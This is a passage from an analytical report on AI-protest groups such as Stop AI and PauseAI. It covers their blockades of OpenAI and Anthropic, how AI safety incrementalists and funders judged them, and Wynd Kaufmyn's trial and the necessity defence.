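On 4 December 2025 police again arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI's headquarters, because a stay-away order from his earlier case barred him from being there. He had left Stop AI by then and had announced on X the day before that he would keep protesting against the company. He was still in jail without bond the next day, so the authorities were no longer quickly releasing arrested protesters, at least not one who kept coming back.

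The largest blockade was at Anthropic, on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people rallied outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway and refused to leave when private security asked. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reported that police made arrests at about 2:30 pm, so the protesters held the doorway for roughly two and a half hours. Officers arrested four people, including Reichstadter, and then formed a wall around the door. A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would be released with a ticket and a court date.

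Stop AI's members attended and kept picketing after the arrests, but the protest was broader than those at OpenAI. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. This is a much narrower demand than Stop AI's ban on everything as capable as GPT-4.

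### The offer of the sidewalk

According to the San Francisco District Attorney, whose account relies on evidence from Kaufmyn's trial, officers told the protesters in February 2025 that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved to the public sidewalk. Kaufmyn and the others refused and were arrested.

If the protesters had moved from the door to the sidewalk, they could have kept their signs, their chants and nearly all of their audience. But the protest would have been a larger version of the sign-holding one six weeks earlier, with no obstruction, arrests or trial. Without these, Stop AI's strategy is hard to tell apart from PauseAI's.

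Where they protested also mattered to Stop AI's activists. Just before chaining the door, Reichstadter said that people had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped to block Anthropic's entrance in 2026, called for nonviolent action "at the location of the crime". Someone who sees the company's work as a crime in progress would not accept a permitted spot beside the door as a substitute for blocking it.

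Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, disagreed. She thanked the police for trying to "fairly accommodate the protest" and said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". On this view, the protesters chose to break the law even though the police had offered them everything they needed to express their opinion. PauseAI's code would have required its volunteers to accept the offer, since stepping onto a sidewalk would hardly have threatened their rights or safety. Jenkins's point about public safety seems exaggerated, though. A chained exit could be dangerous to people inside, but the reports mention no injuries, and police removed the chain that day.

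The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain can't have stopped much work. If the blockade was only symbolic, the protesters could have made the same point from the sidewalk.

A defender would reply that civil disobedience persuades people because the participants sacrifice something, and that a gesture requiring no sacrifice would never have reached a jury. I think this is a reasonable defence of the refusal, but anyone who makes it concedes that the protesters mainly wanted the arrests and the publicity. That makes it harder to argue that they had to chain that door that afternoon to prevent an imminent disaster.

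### How long a small group can hold a door

Stop AI's claim that a few people could "very easily" halt AGI by barricading entrances has not held up, since the known blockades lasted hours at best. In August 2026, a group of students with no apparent connection to Stop AI occupied OpenAI's Washington office, and police ended it after two hours with 13 arrests (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On the day of Anthropic's listing, police in New York quickly arrested at least four people who tried to block the Nasdaq building (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*).

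Stop AI also has too few people to sustain a longer blockade. At Anthropic, police cleared a doorway after two and a half hours by arresting four people. At that rate, keeping one entrance closed would take about 13 arrests for an eight-hour day and more than 3,000 for a working year. Stop AI had about 20 members at a press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial was due to begin. Police would also respond faster once they expected a blockade every morning.

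The plan to continue until a court held the protesters in custody makes this worse, because each time it succeeds, the blockade loses a protester. Stay-away orders have a similar effect. A campaign like this has to recruit volunteers faster than the courts remove them, and Stop AI has never had nearly enough.

Even permanently blocking an office might not delay a new model by much, because staff can often work from home and the computers that train models are in data centres elsewhere. Stop AI's proposal mentions data centres, but its known blockades were all at offices, where it is easier to find an audience.

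### Whether the companies changed anything

There is no sign that OpenAI changed any decision because of the blockades. It did not respond to the group's demands in February 2025 or to KQED's questions that December. Sixteen days after police cut the chain, San Francisco's mayor spoke at the opening of OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay, the same part of the city. Anthropic's listing went ahead in November 2026 and was the largest ever. Its shares closed about 13% below their opening price that day, but nothing links the fall to the protests.

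Some activists had expected outside pressure to do much more. The forum post *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* argued that OpenAI was weaker than it looked, because it was on course to lose $5 billion that year and needed new investment every ten months or less. The post predicted that "OpenAI will fail" if concerned communities seriously worked together against it. OpenAI is still in business. The broad cooperation never happened, so the prediction wasn't fairly tested, but a few blockades were clearly not enough to deter investors.

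Reichstadter makes a more modest claim, telling KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman received a subpoena. He is right about the subpoena, which made national news and would not have been issued without the arrests. The blockades attracted less interest. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, and that no other news outlet came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice, because the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday.

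The growth of the protests is weak evidence that the earlier blockades worked. Turnout rose from about 35 people at OpenAI in February 2025 to more than 100 at Anthropic in November 2026, and the number willing to block the door rose from five to dozens. Stop AI's example may have encouraged some of them, but Coxon's resignation had given the cause a well-known insider two months before the Anthropic protest, and Anthropic's listing was an obvious occasion for one.

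## How incrementalists judged each group

AI companies could ignore the protesters, but other people working on AI safety had more reason to care what the protesters did. These people ask the same politicians for meetings as the activists do and apply to some of the same funders, and outsiders easily confuse the two. Most of their published judgements concern PauseAI and PauseAI US. They have rarely commented on Stop AI, and usually only in passing. Safety researchers at AI companies seem to have said almost nothing about it in public.

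### Who counts as an incrementalist

Some of the sharpest critics of these groups aren't incrementalists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought PauseAI had good reasons to break with PauseAI US, wants a halt, as do many of the people who argued about the break on LessWrong. Transformer counts ControlAI among the activist groups opposing the race to AGI and notes that it is extremely critical of traditional AI safety, although it looks more like an incrementalist group because it lobbies and doesn't hold demonstrations. ControlAI has persuaded British politicians to sign a statement on extinction risk.

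Others fall in between. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, commented under da Rui and Fournes' appeal that PauseAI was "well worth funding". The commenter more or less agreed with the goal of a treaty, but thought other wording would be more palatable to policymakers than "pause". Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, has criticised PauseAI US at length without objecting to a halt.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, now called Coefficient Giving, is the clearest example of an incrementalist institution. Among individuals, the clearest examples are writers on the Effective Altruism Forum who defend working with companies and governments. Few of them speak for an employer, so their comments show what some insiders think rather than any organisation's position.

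### Doubts about a halt

When someone on that forum asked for criticisms of PauseAI, one critic answered that a meaningful pause was "incredibly unlikely". The critic thought that demanding one made sense only for people who consider extinction extremely likely, and that someone who gives extinction a 90% chance is as badly calibrated as someone who is certain that AI will go brilliantly.

A defender asked what chance of death the critic would accept for a shot at utopia, and whether the answer would change if the bet were a game of Russian roulette. This reply has merit, since a person who puts the risk at 10% could still want a pause if it would reduce the risk and the downsides of waiting weren't too great. But an incrementalist can reasonably doubt either condition, and the roulette comparison doesn't address them.

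The unlikelihood of a pause is a weaker objection to PauseAI than it seems. Da Rui and Fournes say organised voters would help any serious safety policy, whether or not a pause ever happens. Elmore makes the same argument for PauseAI US in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, complaining that most effective altruists treat its strategy as a Hail Mary when it "works at all doses".

The member of CeSIA questioned whether politicians need public pressure at all. The American government had recently banned the AI model Fable without any visible public campaign for it, so the member thought one person with contacts in the White House might achieve more than a movement. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without pressure from voters, but argued that a policy one president introduces overnight is easy for another to undo, and that a lasting international agreement would need wider support.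 I think both are right, because access to officials works faster but is worth much less after a change of government.

### The case against early protest

The most careful argument against blockades predates Stop AI. Soon after the open letter calling for a pause, apparently in 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why worried people weren't using civil disobedience, and suggested roadblocks, office occupations and even sabotage of computing equipment. In reply, a commenter imagined a small minority blockading OpenAI after most of their peers had decided it was a bad idea. In that scenario, OpenAI's engineers might become hostile to safety work, the issue might polarise, and the public might associate it with killer robots.

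The commenter thought climate protesters were in a different position, partly because the first few AI protests could shape how people saw the whole subject, whereas one more climate protest, after so many others, was unlikely to have that effect.

The commenter called this a possible "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people could each take an action alone, so that it happens if even one of them misjudges it. Suppose a blockade would do more harm than good, and each of 20 activists has an independent one-in-ten chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though nearly all of them judge correctly. The remedy is to consult widely and take objections seriously before acting.

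This is a strong argument for consultation, but it depends on people forming their opinions independently. If most of them get their opinions from the same few funders and friends, their agreement means less. An activist could also use the argument against the AI companies, since a single reckless developer could cause a disaster.

Another commenter compared AI policy to a professional football match in which the professionals know the rules and are scoring goals until a beginner joins in. The beginner makes the team look bad, and the professionals have to spend energy guarding against the beginner's mistakes. A critic of the insiders answered that the professionals had no strikers and that many were colluding with the other side. The reply was, "That's just completely false. Sorry I can't say more." Because much of incrementalists' influence depends on confidential conversations, they often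 can't show outsiders what their credibility has achieved or how a protest has hurt them.

Some of the damage incrementalists feared is hard to find. Sixty British lawmakers signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind six months after Stop AI chained OpenAI's door in San Francisco. The blockade evidently hadn't stopped lawmakers from backing a protest group, at least in another country. Someone may have lost a meeting in Washington or at OpenAI because of it, but nobody has publicly described such a case.

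Lawful protests attracted criticism too, despite PauseAI's rules about credibility. The critic who doubted that a pause was possible also accused PauseAI of "juvenile stunts" that made AI safety look less serious, and remembered its protesters calling the heads of AI companies evil. When others asked for evidence, the critic found a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis was "reckless", and admitted that they might have misremembered. Another commenter thought these chants were tame for a protest.

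A PauseAI UK organiser noticed a similar reluctance about allies. In the organiser's experience, most people in AI safety support broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. One technical safety researcher who went on the resulting coalition march in London in February 2026 didn't mind the mixture of causes. Other critics find PauseAI too alarming, but this researcher complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned the risk of extinction.

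The forum also held a poll on whether protests for a pause, a stop or a slowdown had been good for the world, bad for it or neither. The same organiser appears to have posted it to settle a prediction market. People voted by clicking "agree" on one of the organiser's comments. Even a clear majority would be a poor guide to incrementalist opinion, because voters chose whether to take part and could include the protesters. The poll also covered PauseAI's marches and Stop AI's blockades in a single question.

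The forum's donation election, in which users vote on which charities should share a pot of money, is a better sign that the forum isn't uniformly hostile. A commenter on Elmore's post recalled that PauseAI US had ranked very well the year before, though not quite high enough to receive money. Elmore accepted that younger and less involved users liked the idea of a pause. She said her quarrel was with the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

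### Objections to tone

Most complaints about tone concern Elmore, and many come from people who share her aims. Kasten wrote that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar of his own while she was associated with it. He said the same of PauseAI for as long as it kept the same name and didn't fully describe how close the two organisations had once been. Yet he had recently told other people that donating to PauseAI US made sense given their values. He objected to personal attacks on himself and others, including the staff of an organisation that lobbies Congress for AI safety.

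Elmore has sometimes been harsh towards people who were already helping her. In the comments on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accused a commenter of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another user pointed out that the man had worked with a member of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and suggested that she was "shooting at the wrong targets".

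One of her defenders argued that her tone attracts people who care about AI risk but are tired of effective altruism's manners. Another, Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, said that without critics like her, people who join AI companies would hear only praise on social media. She might accept losing some insiders for these reasons, but neither is a response to the complaint that she attacks allies.

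Elmore forbids civil disobedience, but her language has still put off at least one possible donor to PauseAI. A rule against lawbreaking and arrests does not stop a group from losing insiders' goodwill for other reasons.

### A disrupted talk and the wrong culprit

Incrementalists also worry that outsiders will blame every group for what one of them does. In the discussion under Elmore's post, for example, a commenter criticised PauseAI for a stunt at Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. When someone asked what the stunt was, the commenter checked with a friend and found that the protesters were from Stop AI. The commenter said they had interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer, which the commenter thought was "pretty nuts". The commenter apologised and removed the accusation against PauseAI.

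Elmore replied that Stop AI "really did us dirty by basically stealing our name" when she expelled its founders. The commenter sympathised.

Even the corrected story was probably wrong about the speaker. Transformer reports that a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at the conference in February 2025, swore at Neil Buddy Shah and called him a murderer. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, and chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If the two accounts describe the same incident, the commenter's friend described Shah as the leader of effective altruism and left out his connection with Anthropic, which was likely why the protester chose him.

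Elmore's complaint about the name is weak if taken literally, because "Stop AI" is an ordinary phrase and is at least as close to "No AGI", the name Kirchner was already using, as it is to "PauseAI". But she was right that people confused the two groups. Someone who followed AI safety closely enough to comment on her post had still blamed her side for the conduct of people she had thrown out.

Another critic on the forum, who may have made a similar mistake, accused PauseAI of copying climate activists and wrote that blockading an AI company's office would only make the protesters look like caricatures of doomsayers. The example fits Stop AI, since PauseAI forbids blockades.

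These cases show that the confusion happens, but not how common it is. One question was enough to clear PauseAI of the disruption, so the confusion can be easy to correct. Elmore told Goldman that she expects such confusion to fade as people learn more about AI, because it will become harder "to paint [all of us] with one brush". That seems too optimistic for the near future, since people inside the field still mix up the groups.

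### What the funding shows

The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, but its support is little evidence of what incrementalists think, since the institute was behind the 2023 pause letter. When PauseAI announced the institute's support in 2025, it was able to advertise four paid jobs. The sums are still small. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since it began, whereas the institute spent about $17 million in 2024 alone.

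The Survival and Flourishing Fund's position is harder to establish. The fund recommends grants, mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute. In the September 2026 argument on LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Oliver Habryka, the site's head, claimed that the fund had turned down PauseAI because it had stopped funding advocacy altogether. He added that the fund refused anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes in which a fictional character advocates it.

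The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, doesn't confirm this in its own account. Its eligibility rules cover matters such as charitable status and location, not advocacy, and it explicitly welcomes policy or legislative advocacy in its special rounds for climate change and animal welfare. The fund therefore can't object to all advocacy, but a private decision to avoid AI protest groups might not appear in its application rules.

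The same fund gave PauseAI US several "speculation grants", which individual advisers can approve quickly, in late 2024. PauseAI US then received nothing in the main round, where a panel compares applicants, and was left with only enough money to last until the end of the year. About a year later Elmore listed the fund among her supporters. The grants and her listing make it unlikely that the fund has long had a ban on all AI advocacy. A newer ban, or one that applied only to PauseAI, is possible, but the only public evidence for it is one person's claim.

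Elmore says Open Philanthropy declined to fund her in 2023 for "nonsensical reasons", and she believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. She gives no evidence of that motive. A commenter on her post observed that a funder may turn down a group because it strongly opposes the group or because it thinks the group narrowly missed its standard.

Open Philanthropy has commented more directly on a connection with Stop AI in the case of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that struggled to raise money. According to the camp's page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, one organiser coordinated its "Stop/Pause AI" projects and worked with several communities, including Stop AI. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this organiser's public positions would make a grant "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had assessed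 the camp disagreed, writing that the leadership's involvement in Stop AI's protests had not been a factor and that involvement in protests was unlikely to be a significant factor "on its own" in decisions about similar programmes.

Open Philanthropy's statement may be the closest a large incrementalist funder has come to a public position on Stop AI, and it is milder than the activists might expect. It is only about people who take part in protests. Open Philanthropy didn't say it would fund a blockade or that it thought blockades were harmless.

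Smaller donors were more concerned. Another camp organiser said their colleague's image was known to be hindering funding, and that some people had given anonymously to protect their own reputations. One potential donor thought that stopping AI was "pretty reasonable and good" but held back because they thought the colleague had become too extreme. This is some of the best evidence for the incrementalists' argument about reputation, because the camp lost money over one organiser's activism even though it mainly trained researchers.

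### Whether caution has slowed anything

The activists answer that insiders have protected their credibility for years while AI development has only sped up. In June 2025 Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her running thread on the forum, that effective altruism had a "courage problem". She wrote that she saw fear in people's eyes at the thought of opposing AI companies or losing "legitimacy". In a farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she called it a delusion to think anyone could change the companies' plans or values from inside. She admitted that she had been making the same mistake by trying to change effective altruism from within.

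Elmore thinks people who join a company to reform it are "quickly captured" and then help each other rationalise staying. She also accuses effective altruists of arguing in a circle by staying away from her protests and then citing the low turnout as a reason to dismiss her strategy. Another activist argued that model registries, safety tests and similar measures achieve little unless a dangerous result triggers a pause. The activist thought AI had arguably already crossed many of the red lines people had set, and nobody had slowed down.

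Some evidence supports them. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the inside game's main achievements. Companies have kept releasing more capable models while employing many safety researchers. But the protests haven't slowed development either, so this evidence doesn't show that protest works better. Incrementalists can also reply that without their work, the same models would have come out with less testing. Neither side can observe what would have happened otherwise, which is probably why this argument has changed so few minds.

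The two approaches can coexist. The CeSIA member valued PauseAI partly because it could publicly challenge prominent sceptics in France, which would have been difficult for an organisation like CeSIA. Such cooperation requires insiders to tolerate some embarrassment and activists to tolerate people who talk to companies. PauseAI's leaders say they want to cooperate, while Elmore has largely given up on it.

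### Support for disobedience

The best-known expert to publicly support Stop AI is David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who later spoke at the blockade of Anthropic. At Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. Gazetteer SF reported him saying that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and were telling everyone to lie down and take it. Krueger had founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with Stop AI.

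Krueger has academic standing in AI and still favours confrontation, but he isn't an incrementalist who changed his mind about blockades. Émile Torres, another prominent supporter, who appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast, is even further from the incrementalists and is one of the best-known critics of effective altruism.

Stop AI has done little to win incrementalists over. Besides the disruption at the conference, a protester shouted during an April 2025 event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI. The group has also criticised Yudkowsky on social media. PauseAI's leaders say Bengio keeps some distance even from their group to protect his position in the middle ground. Since he is that careful about a lawful group, he is very unlikely to endorse one that blocks doors.

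## The prosecutions and the necessity defence

Stop AI wanted its blockades to lead to a jury trial, and it waited almost 21 months for one. Wynd Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, in June 2026. The jury convicted her on all four counts, and she received a two-week jail sentence. No trial has been reported for either of the group's founders, although their cases were older.

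### The founders' cases and the Altman subpoena

Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial on 6 January 2025 for the three blockades of September and October 2024. Stop AI told its supporters that the two would plead necessity because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". It also warned that the court would probably postpone the trial until late January. The charges were still pending on 22 February, when both men took part in a blockade at OpenAI's headquarters that led to charges against Kaufmyn as well.

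By autumn the three were awaiting trial together, and their lawyers wanted Sam Altman as a witness. On 3 November 2025, Altman had just begun a public talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre when a man jumped onto the stage and said he had a subpoena, a formal order to testify. The Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, confirmed the next day that the man worked for it, according to *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025). The incident had looked like a stunt because Stop AI claimed responsibility for it on social media.

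Altman's opinions about AI are relevant only if the defendants can argue that they were preventing something worse, so the subpoena depended on the necessity defence. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash it. KQED reported that Judge Maria E. Evangelista left the question to the trial judge on 21 November. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn said the following June that her lawyers hoped to issue it again. There is no report that Altman testified.

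The trial was supposed to open at the hearing on 21 November, and Levy's (2025) local radio report is headlined *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, but the hearing only set a new date, 5 December. Kirchner did not appear, so Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over his alleged threat.

Reichstadter did appear, and told reporters outside that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes". On 4 December, the day before the new trial date, police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly breaking his stay-away order. A protester under such an order can go to jail for standing at the door with a sign, even without blocking anything. The court then postponed the trial again, to 29 January 2026.

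It is unclear whether prosecutors later dropped Reichstadter's charges, reached a deal with him, or still have the case open. He can't have stood trial in the city before June, because Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to do so. He was free by 1 June, when he spoke on the steps of City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial. Gazetteer SF described him at the time as affiliated with Stop AI, although the group says it removed him in 2025.

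Kirchner's case has presumably stalled, because nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. At the June press conference, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch.

### Kaufmyn's trial

The trial concerned only the blockade of 22 February 2025. No jury is known to have heard evidence about the three in 2024.

The San Francisco District Attorney said the prosecution's evidence covered the chain and padlock on OpenAI's door, the sit-in in front of it, and the protesters' refusal to move to the sidewalk after officers told them they were on private property. The defendants had openly admitted blocking the company, so the prosecution had little trouble proving what happened.

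Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges under California's Penal Code:

| Offence | Section | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Intentionally obstructing people doing business at a place open to the public, and refusing to leave when the owner or police ask |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct or damage a lawful business there |
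| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in a violent or tumultuous way |
| Refusing to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave |

The District Attorney's statement describes the last offence as refusing to disperse "at a riot", but nobody rioted. The same section covers unlawful assemblies.

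The protesters' intent was easy to prove because Kirchner announced through a bullhorn, before they put the chain on, that they were about to lock the company's doors. The officers' warning and the protesters' refusal to comply provided most of the other evidence prosecutors needed. The charge of actually interfering with a business was probably the weakest, because OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday.

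On 9 June the District Attorney announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of all four offences. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The First Amendment protects free speech and assembly, and section 602.1 exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may be what the judge had in mind. If Mishaan's account is right, Kaufmyn has three convictions. Press reports in August still listed business interference among the reasons she was in jail.

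### The sentence and the cases still open

Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. On 22 June Stop AI announced that she had received 14 days. She would serve seven days, because in California each day in jail earns two days of credit. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she began her term on Friday 14 August.

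The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. In February 2025, police had offered to let her stand on a sidewalk a few feet from the door. If the distance is measured from the building, she has lost the right to stand there. That may matter more than a week in jail to someone who wants to keep protesting against OpenAI.

Several outlets called Kaufmyn the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI, but this is true only of jail time after a conviction. Reichstadter had already been in the same county's jail in December 2025 because of his protests at OpenAI, though no court had convicted him.

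Mishaan planned to challenge Kaufmyn's stay-away order at the next court date. There are no reports of how that went or whether Kaufmyn has appealed against the convictions. The newest cases come from the blockade of Anthropic on 19 November 2026, where police arrested Reichstadter and three others. Unless Kirchner has turned up since June, the warrant for his arrest is probably still in force.

### What the necessity defence requires

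A simple example of necessity is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction on the subject, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
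4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has to show that each of these six points is more likely true than not. This is easier than proving them beyond reasonable doubt, the standard the prosecution must meet, but the defence fails if any one point is not proved. The judge first decides whether there is enough evidence on every point for the jury to consider the defence.

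Kaufmyn could meet some of these conditions easily. She didn't help to create the danger from AI. A chained door could have been dangerous in a fire, but that danger is small compared with human extinction. The sincerity of her fear is also hard to doubt, but the fourth condition required her to believe that blocking this particular door was necessary to prevent the harm. The defendants weakened her case on this point when they told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness.

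The fifth condition has the same difficulty. Stop AI could offer plenty of evidence that a reasonable person might fear extinction. Its members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible. He has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%. But a reasonable person could accept that figure and still not believe that padlocking a closed office would reduce the risk.

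### Whether there was an emergency

Nine months after the blockade, Kaufmyn said she thought extinction could come within one to three years. Even if she had said so on the day, that is a long time for an emergency, compared with the hours the hiker in the blizzard has. Reichstadter made the problem worse when he said of the companies' race towards a cliff that "no one knows how close that edge is". That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but a defendant who doesn't know when the harm will come can't easily show that it is imminent.

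Stop AI's argument is stronger than it looks from the dates alone. Whether a situation is an emergency depends on how long there is left to prevent the harm, which can be much less than the time until the harm happens. Suppose a dam will burst in a year, and today is the last day anyone can reach the valve that would relieve the pressure. Someone who breaks a lock to reach the valve is acting in an emergency, even though nobody will drown for a year. If superintelligence would be impossible to stop once it existed, the last chance to act would also come before the disaster.

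To use this argument, Kaufmyn would have to show that 22 February 2025 was something like the last day to act in time to prevent the harm. Nothing suggests that it was. OpenAI wasn't about to switch on a dangerous system that afternoon. Stop AI had chosen the date and advertised the protest in advance, including the plan for several people to risk arrest. It could have held the same blockade a week earlier or later, and it had already held three others.

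By the time of the trial, the jurors also knew that more than 15 months had passed without a catastrophe. They were supposed to judge Kaufmyn by the circumstances when she acted, but this knowledge probably didn't help her defence.

### Whether there was a lawful alternative

PauseAI's record complicates Stop AI's necessity defence. By February 2025, PauseAI had been protesting lawfully for 21 months, with much the same warning about extinction. Stop AI had also held a lawful protest outside OpenAI six weeks before the blockade, and police offered Kaufmyn a lawful alternative on the spot.

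She could answer that the alternative has to be adequate, and that years of letters and marches had not slowed AI development. If the danger was one to three years away, PauseAI's gradual building of public support might well take too long. Some of PauseAI's more visible successes, such as the lawmakers' letter to Google DeepMind, also came after the blockade, so she couldn't have considered them.

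But blockades had not slowed AI development either, so it is hard to call them necessary on the grounds that lawful protest hasn't stopped the companies. A defendant would need some reason to think that the blockade would work where the march had failed. The most plausible reason is that arrests and a trial attract attention, but then the blockade is another way to persuade the public, which people can do legally.

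Judges also have a broader reason to be strict about this. Most people who break the law for a cause have already tried to persuade the government and failed. If courts accepted that failure as proof that lawful methods were inadequate, anyone who lost a political argument could claim necessity, including people whose causes Stop AI's members would find appalling.

Kaufmyn has since made the argument harder for herself. At the announcement of her sentence, she said Stop AI was turning from the companies to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her time as a labour organiser at City College. A city board can't ban superintelligence, but a prosecutor in a future case could point out that Stop AI had found a legal course of action and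 thought it worth taking.

### Whether the jury considered necessity

There seems to be no published report of whether Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence. Before the trial began, Mishaan intended to argue it.

Some evidence suggests that he did. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology, testified as an expert witness, and an expert on AI would have little to say about an ordinary trespass. Kaufmyn said she was surprised to be found guilty on every count after Russell's testimony, which implies that she thought it could have led to an acquittal. ynet also wrote that the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law, but it was drawing on reports from the United States and Britain, and this could be an inference from the verdict.

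The length of the trial doesn't show whether the judge allowed the necessity defence. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed it and fewer if not. The trial was due to begin on Monday 1 June, and the District Attorney announced the verdict on Tuesday 9 June, a span of nine calendar days but at most seven court days.

A jury may also hear from an expert without being free to acquit on grounds of necessity. A judge can hear the evidence first and then rule that it is insufficient to support the defence, or can admit it because it bears on another question, such as the defendant's state of mind. Both have happened in cases involving other movements.

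### The Delta 5

In September 2014 five climate activists, later known as the Delta 5, blocked an oil train in Everett, Washington. According to Common Dreams, their trial in January 2016 was the first in which an American judge allowed defendants to argue necessity over a climate protest. But after the jury had heard the evidence, Judge Anthony Howard told it not to consider the defence. He said he was convinced that the defendants were "part of the solution" to climate change, but that precedent bound him regardless of his personal beliefs.

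The jury convicted the five of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing the train. They avoided jail, and the acquittal also spared them a claim for the railway company's financial losses. Afterwards, one juror said, "Thanks for the education," and jurors and defendants reportedly hugged.

This is close to what Stop AI hoped for, even though the defence failed. The Delta 5 presented their case, and at least some of the jurors seem to have sympathised. Kaufmyn's jurors convicted her on every charge, including obstruction, and there is no report of a similar conversation with them. She said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

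The Delta 5 had some advantages. They blocked an oil train, so their obstruction was fairly directly connected to the harm. Climate change was also already happening in 2014, whereas the extinction that Stop AI fears is a prediction. If the jury couldn't consider necessity even in that case, Kaufmyn's chances were poor, though a Washington state judge's ruling doesn't bind California courts.

### The animal-rights ruling

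A California decision from just before Kaufmyn's trial is more directly relevant. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, whose members enter farms without permission to film the animals and sometimes take them away. In 2023 a Sonoma County jury convicted Hsiung of trespass and conspiracy over incursions at a chicken farm and a duck farm. The state's Court of Appeal ruled on his case on 30 April 2026. Simpson's summary for farm businesses, *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, sets out the court's reasoning.

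The court rejected the necessity defence as a matter of law, meaning that no reasonable jury could have accepted it on the evidence. Its main reason was that the activists had planned too carefully to be reacting to an emergency. They had taken legal advice, hired a vet to assess footage of the animals, trained people for different roles, and timed the incursions to coincide with an animal-rights conference. Hsiung also had a legal alternative. California lets private citizens file an animal cruelty complaint and ask for official action, and there was no evidence that he had done so.

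Both points apply to the blockade of OpenAI. Stop AI had done less preparation than Hsiung, but it had announced the protest, recruited people to risk arrest and brought a chain and a padlock. The second point is slightly better for Kaufmyn than for Hsiung. Cruelty to animals is already a crime, so Hsiung could have asked the authorities to enforce the law, but no law prohibited building superintelligence. Kaufmyn would have had to ask for a new one, which takes much longer. But a court could just as easily see the lack of a law as a sign that legislators had not accepted her view of the danger.

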